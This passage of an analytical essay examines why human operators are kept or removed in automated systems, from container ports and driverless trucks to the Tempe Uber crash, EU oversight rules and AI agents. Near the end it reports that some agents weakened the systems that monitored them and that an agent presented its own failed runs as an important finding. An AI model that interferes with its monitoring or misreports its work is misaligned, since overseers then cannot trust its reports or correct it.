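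The next step is to replace the drivers who move containers between the quay and the yard. Some terminals use flat driverless carriers, which a crane has to load and unload. Others use automated straddle carriers, which stand over a container and lift it without a crane. A few terminals have moved quay crane operators from a cabin high above the ship to a desk.

Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 terminals with some automation, or 9% of the about 850 worldwide. It lists 50 of them as semi-automated. Rodrigue's *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025* gives the split of the other 26.

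| Type | What is automated | Terminals in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated | Stacking in the yard | 50 |
| Fully automated | Stacking, and transport between quay and yard | 16 |
| Completely automated | Both of these, with automated or remotely operated quay cranes | 10 |

Calling a terminal "completely automated" is misleading, because people still work there. Remotely operated cranes have operators, and dockworkers fasten and unfasten containers on the ships.

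### Whether port automation pays

*Container Port Automation*, a 2021 study by the OECD-linked International Transport Forum, found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, and that a port's size, location and organisation mattered more. According to the summary in Hansa (2021), automation reduced labour costs but raised capital costs, so whether it saved money depended on local wages and on how many workers the machines replaced. The study also found little solid evidence that automation had made terminals safer overall.

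The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates questions for Congress, looked for better data but did not find enough to draw broad conclusions, so its *Port Infrastructure* (2024) relies mainly on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators, unions and other organisations. Two terminal operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Others said it let them stack containers more densely, which helps where a port has no room to expand. One terminal had two or three injuries a month before it installed automated cranes and none in the months afterwards.

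A few of the ports and operators told GAO that automated cargo equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it might need replacing. One interviewee thought a terminal had to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU (20-foot container equivalents) a year to earn a return. Many automated terminals are smaller than that, so either the threshold is too high or some owners had other reasons to automate.

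The two reviews disagree about ports that mainly transfer containers from one ship to another. The Forum's study considered them poor candidates for automation because their traffic varies so much, and it is easier to call in extra dockworkers for a busy day than to buy extra cranes. Some of GAO's interviewees thought them good candidates because the work is simpler when few containers leave by road. Singapore, which is mainly a transfer port, has automated, but so has Rotterdam, where much of the cargo continues inland, so the share of containers transferred between ships probably doesn't determine whether a port automates.

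A 2023 survey of terminals that had automated found slightly better results. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation*, managers had hoped above all for better safety, and they largely got it. They saved slightly more on labour than they expected and had fewer disruptions from illness and labour disputes. But they had overestimated how far the cost of handling each container would fall. The managers were judging their own projects, and the survey left out terminals that had abandoned automation.

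In Los Angeles and Long Beach, employers and unions paid for rival studies. The employers' study found that automated terminals handled 44% more containers than the others, and that paid hours there grew more than twice as fast between 2015 and 2021, according to PMA (2025), the West Coast employers' association. The union's study attributed the extra cargo to larger sites and to business diverted from neighbouring terminals, according to APM Research Lab. It estimated that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of roughly 13,000 jobs, SupplyChainBrain reports. Both studies could be right about hours, because if a terminal needs half as many hours per container but triples its traffic by taking cargo from its neighbours, its own hours rise by 50% while the port's total falls.

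### Auckland's abandoned project

In 2016 the port of Auckland, New Zealand, decided to use automated straddle carriers to stack containers and load lorries. According to McBeth's *Ports of Auckland to go ahead with automation plan*, the port expected to raise its capacity from 900,000 TEU a year to at least 1.6 million and to cut about 50 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. The work was supposed to take about three years.

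The port abandoned the unfinished project in June 2022 and wrote off about NZ$65 million. One automated carrier had lost control and hit a stack of containers in November 2020, and another malfunctioned the following June, according to a union statement on Scoop. *Lessons in Failure*, a report by the International Transport Workers' Federation, argues that managers overestimated the benefits and ignored warnings from their workers. It cites an independent review, commissioned by the city council that owns the port, that criticised the managers for ignoring those warnings.

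Unions opposed the Auckland project from the start, so they are not neutral judges of why it failed, but the delays and the write-off are not in doubt. The port had one owner and a fenced site, and the union had not been able to block the plan, yet this control did not produce a working system.

### Rotterdam, Qingdao and the US West Coast

Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993. Dutch dockworkers bargained over who would bear the losses from automation, but did not stop it. In January 2016 they held a 24-hour strike because they expected two new automated terminals to take work from the older ones. Employers later agreed not to make anyone redundant before mid-2020. Deals like this are fairly common, and others in the Forum's study included higher wages or early retirement.

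The Chinese port of Qingdao opened an automated terminal in 2017. State media reported that nine people could handle a ship that had once needed about 60. The figure comes from publicity for the terminal and may exclude maintenance staff or programmers. The port had no independent union to bargain with, so it could keep the savings.

The ILWU, the dockworkers' union on the US West Coast, accepted automation in its 2008 contract in return for better benefits. Under the contract, the union acknowledges that robots will replace some equipment operators and may not interfere with labour-saving machinery. In exchange, ILWU members maintain and repair the new machines, and registered dockworkers who can't find full-time work may qualify for a guaranteed weekly income. In 2023 the union won a rule on how many mechanics must work at automated terminals but had less success undoing its earlier concessions,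 according to S&P Global.

### The East Coast strike and contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, took the opposite position. On 1 October 2024 its members began their first coastwide strike since 1977. They returned to work after three days with a promise of higher pay but no agreement on automation.

One of the ILA's main concerns was the terminal at Bayonne, New Jersey, where yard cranes were partly automated. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, this let the employer assign several cranes to one worker, who lifted and placed containers by video. The union broke off talks in November over the employers' proposals for more such equipment (Angell, 2024, *Zero automation tolerance*). The two sides reached a deal in January 2025, and nearly 99% of voting members approved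 it (Fortune, 2025). Top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63 over six years.

USMX's *Master Contract*, named after the employers' alliance that signed it, runs until 30 September 2030. These are its main terms on automation.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Full automation | No terminals or cargo-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction" |
| Quay cranes | No remote operation |
| New yard cranes | Remote operation allowed, but the operator must control the container's vertical and horizontal movement |
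| Staffing of new yard cranes | At least one operator per crane while the terminal is serving ships and lorries at the same time |
| Existing rail-mounted yard cranes | Operation and staffing stay as they were |
| Other new technology | The two sides must first agree on staffing, or go to arbitration |
| Clerical work | No automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing |
| Violations | $10,000 a day; the union may stop work if the employer won't admit the violation |

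The ban on full automation is narrower than it sounds, because people still work at every automated terminal. It seems to rule out equipment that nobody controls, such as driverless carriers. The rule for yard cranes probably matters more. It prevents employers from repeating the Bayonne arrangement with new cranes during busy periods, and it requires the operator to have real control over the container, not just sit beside a machine that does everything.

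The employers also gained, because the contract explicitly lets terminals use the new cranes to stack containers more densely. In terms of the earlier rule, the owners get much of the extra output (G) but give up much of the saving in wages (W). Owners can accept this more easily at a port that has run out of land than at one where they only want to cut costs.

### How much site control explains

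The order in which terminals automate fits the site-control argument. They start in the stacking yard, where they can keep people out entirely. Transport to the quay is harder to automate because the vehicles cross areas where people work. Quay cranes usually come last. They reach into a ship that belongs to another company and moves with the water. They are also technically difficult to automate, so control is not the only possible reason for this order.

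A port also has to admit outside traffic, even though it is fenced. Thousands of lorries may enter in a day, and their drivers don't work for the terminal. Shipping lines decide how many containers arrive at once. If a mine's trucks stop for an hour, the mine can let ore pile up, but a similar stoppage at a port may delay a ship and make it miss its place at the next port.

Union power explains how automated terminals operate better than it explains how many there are. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Terminals in the United States* lists six of 84 terminals as automated, or 7.1%, compared with 9% worldwide. At the world rate, the country would have seven or eight. The comparison is rough because the American count may include more small terminals, and other countries have strong dockworkers' unions too. But West Coast employers have had the right to automate since 2008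 and had automated only three terminals by 2025, which suggests that many didn't expect it to pay. Those three terminals automated container transport as well as the yard, while the three on the East Coast automated only the yard.

Union bargaining matters most when the savings from automation are small relative to the investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mine spends $70 million to save $30 million a year in wages, and a terminal spends $500 million to save $35 million a year. The mine recovers its money in a little over two years and the terminal in about 14. If a union keeps half the jobs, the mine needs less than five years, which is still a good investment. The terminal needs almost 29 years, which is probably longer than its cranes will last.

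Weak unions may also have made it easier for the mines to automate. Most Pilbara mining companies had replaced union agreements with individual contracts by the end of the 1990s, so the effects of Rio Tinto's control of the site and of its workforce can't be fully separated. The Canadian oil company Suncor is a better comparison because its drivers had a strong union, Unifor. In 2018 Suncor announced more than 150 driverless trucks for its oil sands mines, where it expected a net loss of about 400 jobs. Unifor campaigned against the plan, but Suncor went ahead.

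## Operators kept for liability and legitimacy

A mining company is responsible for almost everything that happens on its site. But if a driverless truck kills a member of the public on a public road, the victim's family, the police and the press will want to know who was responsible. Many people therefore suspect that companies and governments keep human operators mainly to take the blame, or to make the machines look properly supervised.

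Operators sometimes take more blame than their control over the machine justifies, but there is much less evidence that companies keep them to take the blame. In the best-documented recent case, an observer sat in the driver's seat because a truck maker asked for one, and the operating company did without observers once it bought trucks from another maker.

### Four conditions for effective authority

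The four things that separate a real operator from a nominal one can serve as a test.

| Condition | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough time is left after a typical operator would notice the problem | Measure how quickly people notice faults during ordinary shifts |
| Information | The operator can see the problem, not just the machine's conclusion about it | Stage faults in which the instruments are wrong |
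| Practised skill | The operator has recently done the task, for real or in a simulator | Retest people after months of only watching |
| Permission | The operator can refuse or stop without fear of punishment | Find out what happened to people who stopped the machine unnecessarily |

An operator must meet all four conditions at once, and whether they can depends on the fault. Someone in a truck at 65 mph has about ten seconds to act after seeing a stopped car 300 metres ahead, but may have less than one second if a front tyre bursts.

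A harder case is a person who can stop the machine but almost never needs to. In September 2026, Kodiak's self-driving trucks were running between Dallas and Houston without their safety observers taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). The company planned to remove the observers by the end of the year.

These observers may still be a real safeguard even if they never have to intervene. That depends on whether they could act if needed, which a record of uneventful trips does little to show. Staged faults would be a better test. If an observer caught 20 out of 20, the result would show with 95% confidence that they could catch at least 86% of similar faults. It would probably overstate their performance on routine trips, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

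### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The times below come from the federal investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

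| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected anyone | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and labelled her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changed the label between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, but held off braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
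| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Still travelling at 39 mph | Turned the wheel |

Each time the software changed the label, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car did not warn the driver when the delay began.

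Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

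The driver's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet that Uber used to display information about the car.

An attentive driver would probably have met all four conditions. At 45 mph on that road, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked fully could have stopped short of Herzberg if they noticed her about 2.6 seconds before the car would have reached her. A driver who relied on the car's alert would have had a fifth of a second to respond. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much further than the car's video suggested, and concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

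Uber had made driver inattention more likely. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, while a rival, Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). It also rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the driver. The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

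The driver faced criminal charges, but the people who had designed the braking delay or removed the second crew member did not. In 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

### Moral crumple zones

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can instead protect the reputation of the machine and the people who built it, by taking the blame for a failure the operator had only limited control over.

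Her main evidence is the news coverage of two accidents. Two weeks after Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A month later, the Associated Press mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end of a story. After Air France 447, American reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had known that the speed sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

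Elish also describes how rules can produce this result. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. The autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has officially worked, and only the pilot can be at fault.

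Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In the 1980s its software caused massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong. The press also learned of the accidents almost two years after the first, when inquiries had already found the fault. Elish therefore expects operators to take most of the blame just after a sudden, widely reported accident.

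Two accidents and a selection of headlines can't show how often this happens. The official inquiries into both accidents also criticised equipment, training and design, and after the 737 MAX crashes Boeing took far more of the blame than the pilots. Some broader support comes from an experiment by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, which asked people to assign blame for imaginary deaths in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made a mistake, people put more of the blame on whichever had made it. When both did, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

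The Tempe crash involved mistakes on both sides, so it fits that result well. It fits Elish's definition less well, because the driver had real control but was not using it. It was unfair that the law did so little about everyone else involved.

### Kept to carry the blame

An operator can become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's failures, without anyone intending it. Showing that a company keeps an operator for this purpose requires evidence that it wanted a person to be held responsible.

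Elish reports that in 2015 Tesla proposed that a car driving itself should change lanes only after the person at the wheel approved the move with the turn signal. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said drivers using the software released that year could not yet "abdicate responsibility". The signal also gave drivers a chance to check for traffic, so its purpose was not only legal.

Keeping a human operator doesn't always protect the company from liability. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned the other two-thirds to the driver and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

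Keeping an operator protects a company from liability even less when the operator is its employee. In American and British law, an employer generally has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work. A haulage company whose observer carelessly fails to brake is therefore still liable, and its lawyers have to answer for the observer's carelessness as well as the machine's fault.

Employing observers in driverless trucks just to shift liability also looks likely to lose money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each truck covers 200,000 miles a year and that the trucks have one crash costing the company $20 million every 100 million miles. The expected cost is $40,000 a year per truck, while observers to cover those miles might cost $250,000. The company would lose money even if the observers moved the whole liability to someone else. Observers who prevent crashes could still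 be worth paying for during the early months, when one death might end the whole programme.

Liability gives manufacturers a reason to keep private owners in charge of their cars, but it gives companies that run their own fleets much less reason to keep paid operators.

### Kept to reassure people

In 1954, some New York landlords reportedly kept attendants in automatic elevators until tenants felt brave enough to ride alone. This is still one of the clearer examples of keeping operators to reassure passengers. Surveys suggest that self-driving cars should need operators for the same reason. In early 2025, the American motoring association AAA found that about six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

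Robotaxi companies such as Waymo have removed their in-car staff despite public fear of driverless cars. A service needs only enough willing passengers to fill its cars, so it can succeed even if most people are afraid of it. The opinion of people who never ride matters more when a city or state decides whether to allow the service.

Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a monitor. By August 2026 the Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla said in early September that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Waymo about 200 million miles ahead.

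On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offered rides without a monitor in the car. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists the others as Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (*特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026).

Some of the supervision has moved to remote operators. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports. If that reading is right, Tesla has taken the operator out of these cars but still relies on one remotely. A person watching from an office does little to reassure a nervous passenger, which suggests that Tesla keeps remote staff for their practical work.

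### Kept to satisfy a rule or contract

Rules require a licensed operator to watch a reactor whose safety does not depend on one. An old agreement kept firemen on locomotives after there was no fire to tend. A business partner can also lead a company to keep operators it does not need.

Aurora, another developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. On some trips an observer rode in the back of the cab. Less than three weeks after the launch, Aurora moved the observer to the driver's seat. Aurora's chief executive wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for this because they contained prototype parts. Aurora said its own tests had shown that the truck did not need anyone in that seat.

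It is unclear whether this observer had real authority to intervene. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the vehicle and that the software would handle everything, including pulling over in an emergency. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. Both may be true, since a person in the driver's seat can reach the pedals. But an observer whose employer has said that driving is not part of the job might hesitate for a second or two before using them.

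Later events came close to testing why the observer was there. Aurora bought trucks from a different maker, International, and had another company fit them with its equipment. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) said that these trucks would run without a "partner-requested observer". Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that they entered service in July 2026 with nobody behind the wheel, and that Aurora planned to use them across its ten driverless routes. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that in July PACCAR still had no plan to remove drivers from its own autonomous trucks.

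The roads, the state law and the operating company were the same, so PACCAR's request was very probably the reason for the observer. The new trucks had newer hardware, which weakens the comparison a little. PACCAR may have doubted the prototype parts, feared a lawsuit if one failed, or both, but its motive is harder to establish.

### Green's case against required oversight

Governments increasingly require a person to oversee software that helps decide who receives bail, benefits or a visa. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He also argued that relying on this oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed software and harder to hold anyone but the overseer responsible.

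Green relies partly on experiments run with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. Online participants read descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each would commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. Some also saw a score from a risk-prediction program. The score improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the program alone. They could not tell when the score was wrong, and it raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones.

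The participants were not judges, but later experiments with professionals found similar problems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, so experience helped but did not solve the problem.

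Other results support Green less clearly. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. The problem may be that people defer to advice of any kind. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. But when the person alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

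These experiments measure average accuracy on tasks where the machine gives advice. They are weaker evidence about operators who are there to catch rare, dangerous failures. Waymo estimates that its test drivers prevented 62% of contacts, which is evidence that some overseers do this well, at least when it is their whole job.

The experiments also don't test whether oversight makes flawed systems more acceptable. Green's evidence on that point comes from court decisions and the policies themselves. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a commercial risk score whose formula was secret, partly because the judges were free to disregard it. The ruling shows that the court accepted oversight as a safeguard, but not that it would have banned the score without it.

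Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed overseers can do their job. Agencies would then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. The simulator trials for NuScale's three-person crew were an attempt to produce that kind of evidence.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act meets Green's objection halfway. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including software used in hiring, lending and policing and in the safe running of gas and electricity supplies. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

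- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its decision
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

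These rules cover the overseer's information, skill and permission to act. They don't guarantee the overseer a minimum amount of time to act or require a trial to show that typical overseers catch the system's errors. A company could meet many of the requirements by giving overseers a training course and a stop button.

Article 14 also doesn't apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it updates those laws. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

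### Arguments for keeping a named person

Even an overseer who rarely changes the outcome might be worth having. One argument is that people speak up about problems when they know they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found some support for this in a simulated flying task, where students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from trusting the automation too much. In an earlier experiment, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no difference, though those who felt accountable checked the automation more often.

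Accountability can also make people hide problems, as when pilots conceal mental illness for fear of losing their licences. In Tempe, the driver was legally responsible but still looked away from the road. Accountability probably works best when the person has something definite to check and can report a problem without being punished.

Another argument for keeping human operators is that people harmed by a machine's decision can appeal to them. This matters more for benefits and loans than for trucks. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used automated income averaging to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. From 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. People who appealed could escape their debts, but the government kept the scheme going until late 2019 without challenging the rulings in court. An appeal needs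 a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision, but that reviewer doesn't have to be the machine's operator.

The best-supported argument for keeping operators is that they make it possible to return to manual control. After the Fort Totten crash, Washington Metro could suspend automatic driving at once because every train already had an operator who could drive it. Managers of a driverless line with the same doubts would have had to keep running trains automatically or close the line while they trained drivers. But this advantage lasts only while operators keep their driving skills. Metro's operators sometimes drove by hand before the crash, whereas an observer who has been told not to drive gets no practice.

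## Applying the cases to AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little human approval along the way. If a company asks one to fix a billing error, the agent might search the code for the cause, change several files, run the tests and put the new version into service. The programmer who used to do this may now only set the task and check the result, and the company has to decide whether to keep that check.

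Some writers expect competition to remove human operators, as it helped to do on trading floors. Others expect operators to stay for decades because organisations, laws and liability change slowly. AI agents differ from earlier machines in ways that mostly support the first forecast, but they still make too many mistakes to do most jobs unchecked.

### The argument from competition

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It responded to a proposal to make AI safe by building only "tools", which would answer questions or make predictions while people approved and carried out every action. Branwen argued that such tools would lose out to agents. Applied to the people who approve the actions, the argument has four steps:

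1. A system that acts by itself is more useful than one that waits for approval.
2. Companies compete, so they build and buy the more useful system.
3. Machines work faster than people can check them, so every approval costs time that a rival could save.
4. Companies therefore remove the people who give approval, even if they would have preferred to keep them.

Branwen gives reasons for the first step based partly on cost and partly on learning. An agent can try things, see what happens and improve, so Branwen expected agents to become more intelligent as well as more efficient. Today's models complicate the argument about learning, though not the one about cost, because they get much of their ability from predicting text people have already written, without taking any action.

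The second step has come true, since the leading AI companies now sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies build agents because they make business sense and users want them. It also argues that developers couldn't reliably build docile tools even if they tried, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. But a company can buy an agent and still pay someone to supervise it, so none of this establishes the last two steps.

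The third step depends on how much harm a delay does. A trader can lose money by reacting a fraction of a second late, but few office jobs are that time-sensitive. Agents can also be slow. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on a demanding set of tests, and more than four minutes to start answering. If a person then spends an hour checking the work, it takes an hour and three-quarters in total. A rival that skips the check finishes more than twice as fast, but that difference hardly matters for work such as an annual tax return.

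Wages may be a stronger reason than speed to remove the checker. The same tests cost an average of $26.54 per task, so an hour's check at $80 would make the task four times as expensive. The check is still worth paying for if it prevents more than $80 of losses per task on average. If a mistake costs $1,000, the checker would have to catch one in at least 8% of tasks. If a mistake costs $100,000, one in every 1,250 tasks would be enough. Competition should therefore remove checkers first where agents' mistakes are rare or inexpensive, even if speed doesn't matter. Lower fees were also the main reason the German bond contract moved to screens.

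### The argument from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do so. Their argument also has four steps:

1. An invention changes little until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around it.
2. This reorganisation happens at the speed of people and institutions, however fast the invention improves.
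3. Where mistakes are dangerous, safety rules and liability slow it down further.
4. People will therefore stay in control of important work for decades, although more of their work will consist of controlling AI.

In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses coding to illustrate the first step. The language model is the invention, and the AI code editor is the product. Early adoption means individuals using AI to make simple apps, and full adaptation might mean software tailored to each person. Testing the model gives little information about which of the later stages anyone has reached.

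For the third step, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting existing diagnoses. This gives hospitals good reason to be cautious, but many had adopted the program before outside researchers tested it, so the case is poor evidence that hospitals are cautious in practice.

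Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the argument for a period of much faster progress. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such bottlenecks as permanent or always desirable. They ask how to make drug testing faster and criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

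The last step is the weakest, because slow adoption can delay the removal of operators without preventing it. AT&T eventually closed its manual exchanges, though it took almost sixty years. Adoption also isn't always slow. New York lost about 70% of its elevator attendants within 13 years of the first automatic elevators for busy offices.

The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as past technologies. The objection is logically correct, but it doesn't show that AI will spread any faster. How fast it spreads depends on how agents differ from earlier machines.

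### Where the analogy fails

Earlier machines usually did one fixed task. An automatic telephone switch could connect a call but not write the billing ticket, so AT&T had to reorganise the work around it. An agent that takes over a clerk's main task may also be able to handle the related forms, emails and records. This makes interdependence between tasks a weaker reason to delay automation, but does not remove it. Someone still has to give the agent access to the company's systems and write down rules that the staff know only by habit, and customers and suppliers may keep working in the old way.

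Software also needs no new track or building. Converting Line 1 of the Paris metro took years, while a company can give thousands of employees access to an agent in a day. This lowers the cost of conversion (C) in the earlier rule for when removing operators pays. It also makes a trial easy to reverse, at least until the people who knew how to do the work have left.

Because AI agents are easy to copy, one can check another, as one pilot checks the other. Suppose that each of two checkers misses 10% of mistakes. If their misses are independent, only 1% of mistakes will get past both. But two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same kinds of mistakes. If half of each copy's misses are mistakes that neither copy can detect, about 5% will get past both. Reactor protection systems have the same weakness when all four channels share a calibration error.

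Most office work has no licensed operator and no certification test. An airline that wants to fly with one pilot must first prove that this is as safe as flying with two, but a company that replaces a bookkeeper with an agent usually doesn't have to prove anything. The cost of permission (P) is then close to zero, and much of the third step of the second argument no longer applies. Office workers also have little union cover, with few equivalents of the railway and port unions that won limits on automation.

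An agent may also be able to interfere with its own supervision, which a haul truck or an elevator can't do. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. At Texas City, a failed instrument misled the operators, but an agent with wide access to a company's computers could change the records that its supervisor reads. A supervisor therefore needs some information that the agent can't alter, and a way to stop the agent that it can't alter either. The chemical plant at Yokkaichi took this precaution by keeping its alarms and interlocks independent of the learning program.

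### Whether agents can do the whole job

Both arguments partly concern what happens once full automation is feasible, which it probably isn't yet for most office jobs. The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models met 65% of the requirements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next month that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

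An agent that scores 82% can't necessarily do 82% of the job. If a task has 20 requirements and the agent has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. To meet all 20 in 90% of attempts, it would need a 99.5% chance on each. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the agent would probably meet all 20 more often than this calculation suggests, but someone still has to find and fix the mistakes.

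Finding an agent's mistakes can take as much skill as doing the work. In one task, an agent using GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusion would have had little reason to doubt it.

Epoch's test also understates what agents can do, because Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably on most first attempts. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, and they expect the same for other tasks as models reach the standard for each. An employee could therefore lose many tasks while agents still failed every published test.

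A second benchmark, GDPx, covers areas such as finance, trading and software engineering. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored just 12% when the benchmark launched in early November. The benchmark was designed to be hard for the best models, so the score is a poor guide to ordinary work. Price is a separate obstacle. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan et al., 2026) says that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. The small bakery had the same problem with its camera system, although switching to a cheaper model is easier than switching to a cheaper camera system.

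### Keeping human authority on purpose

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its AI models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

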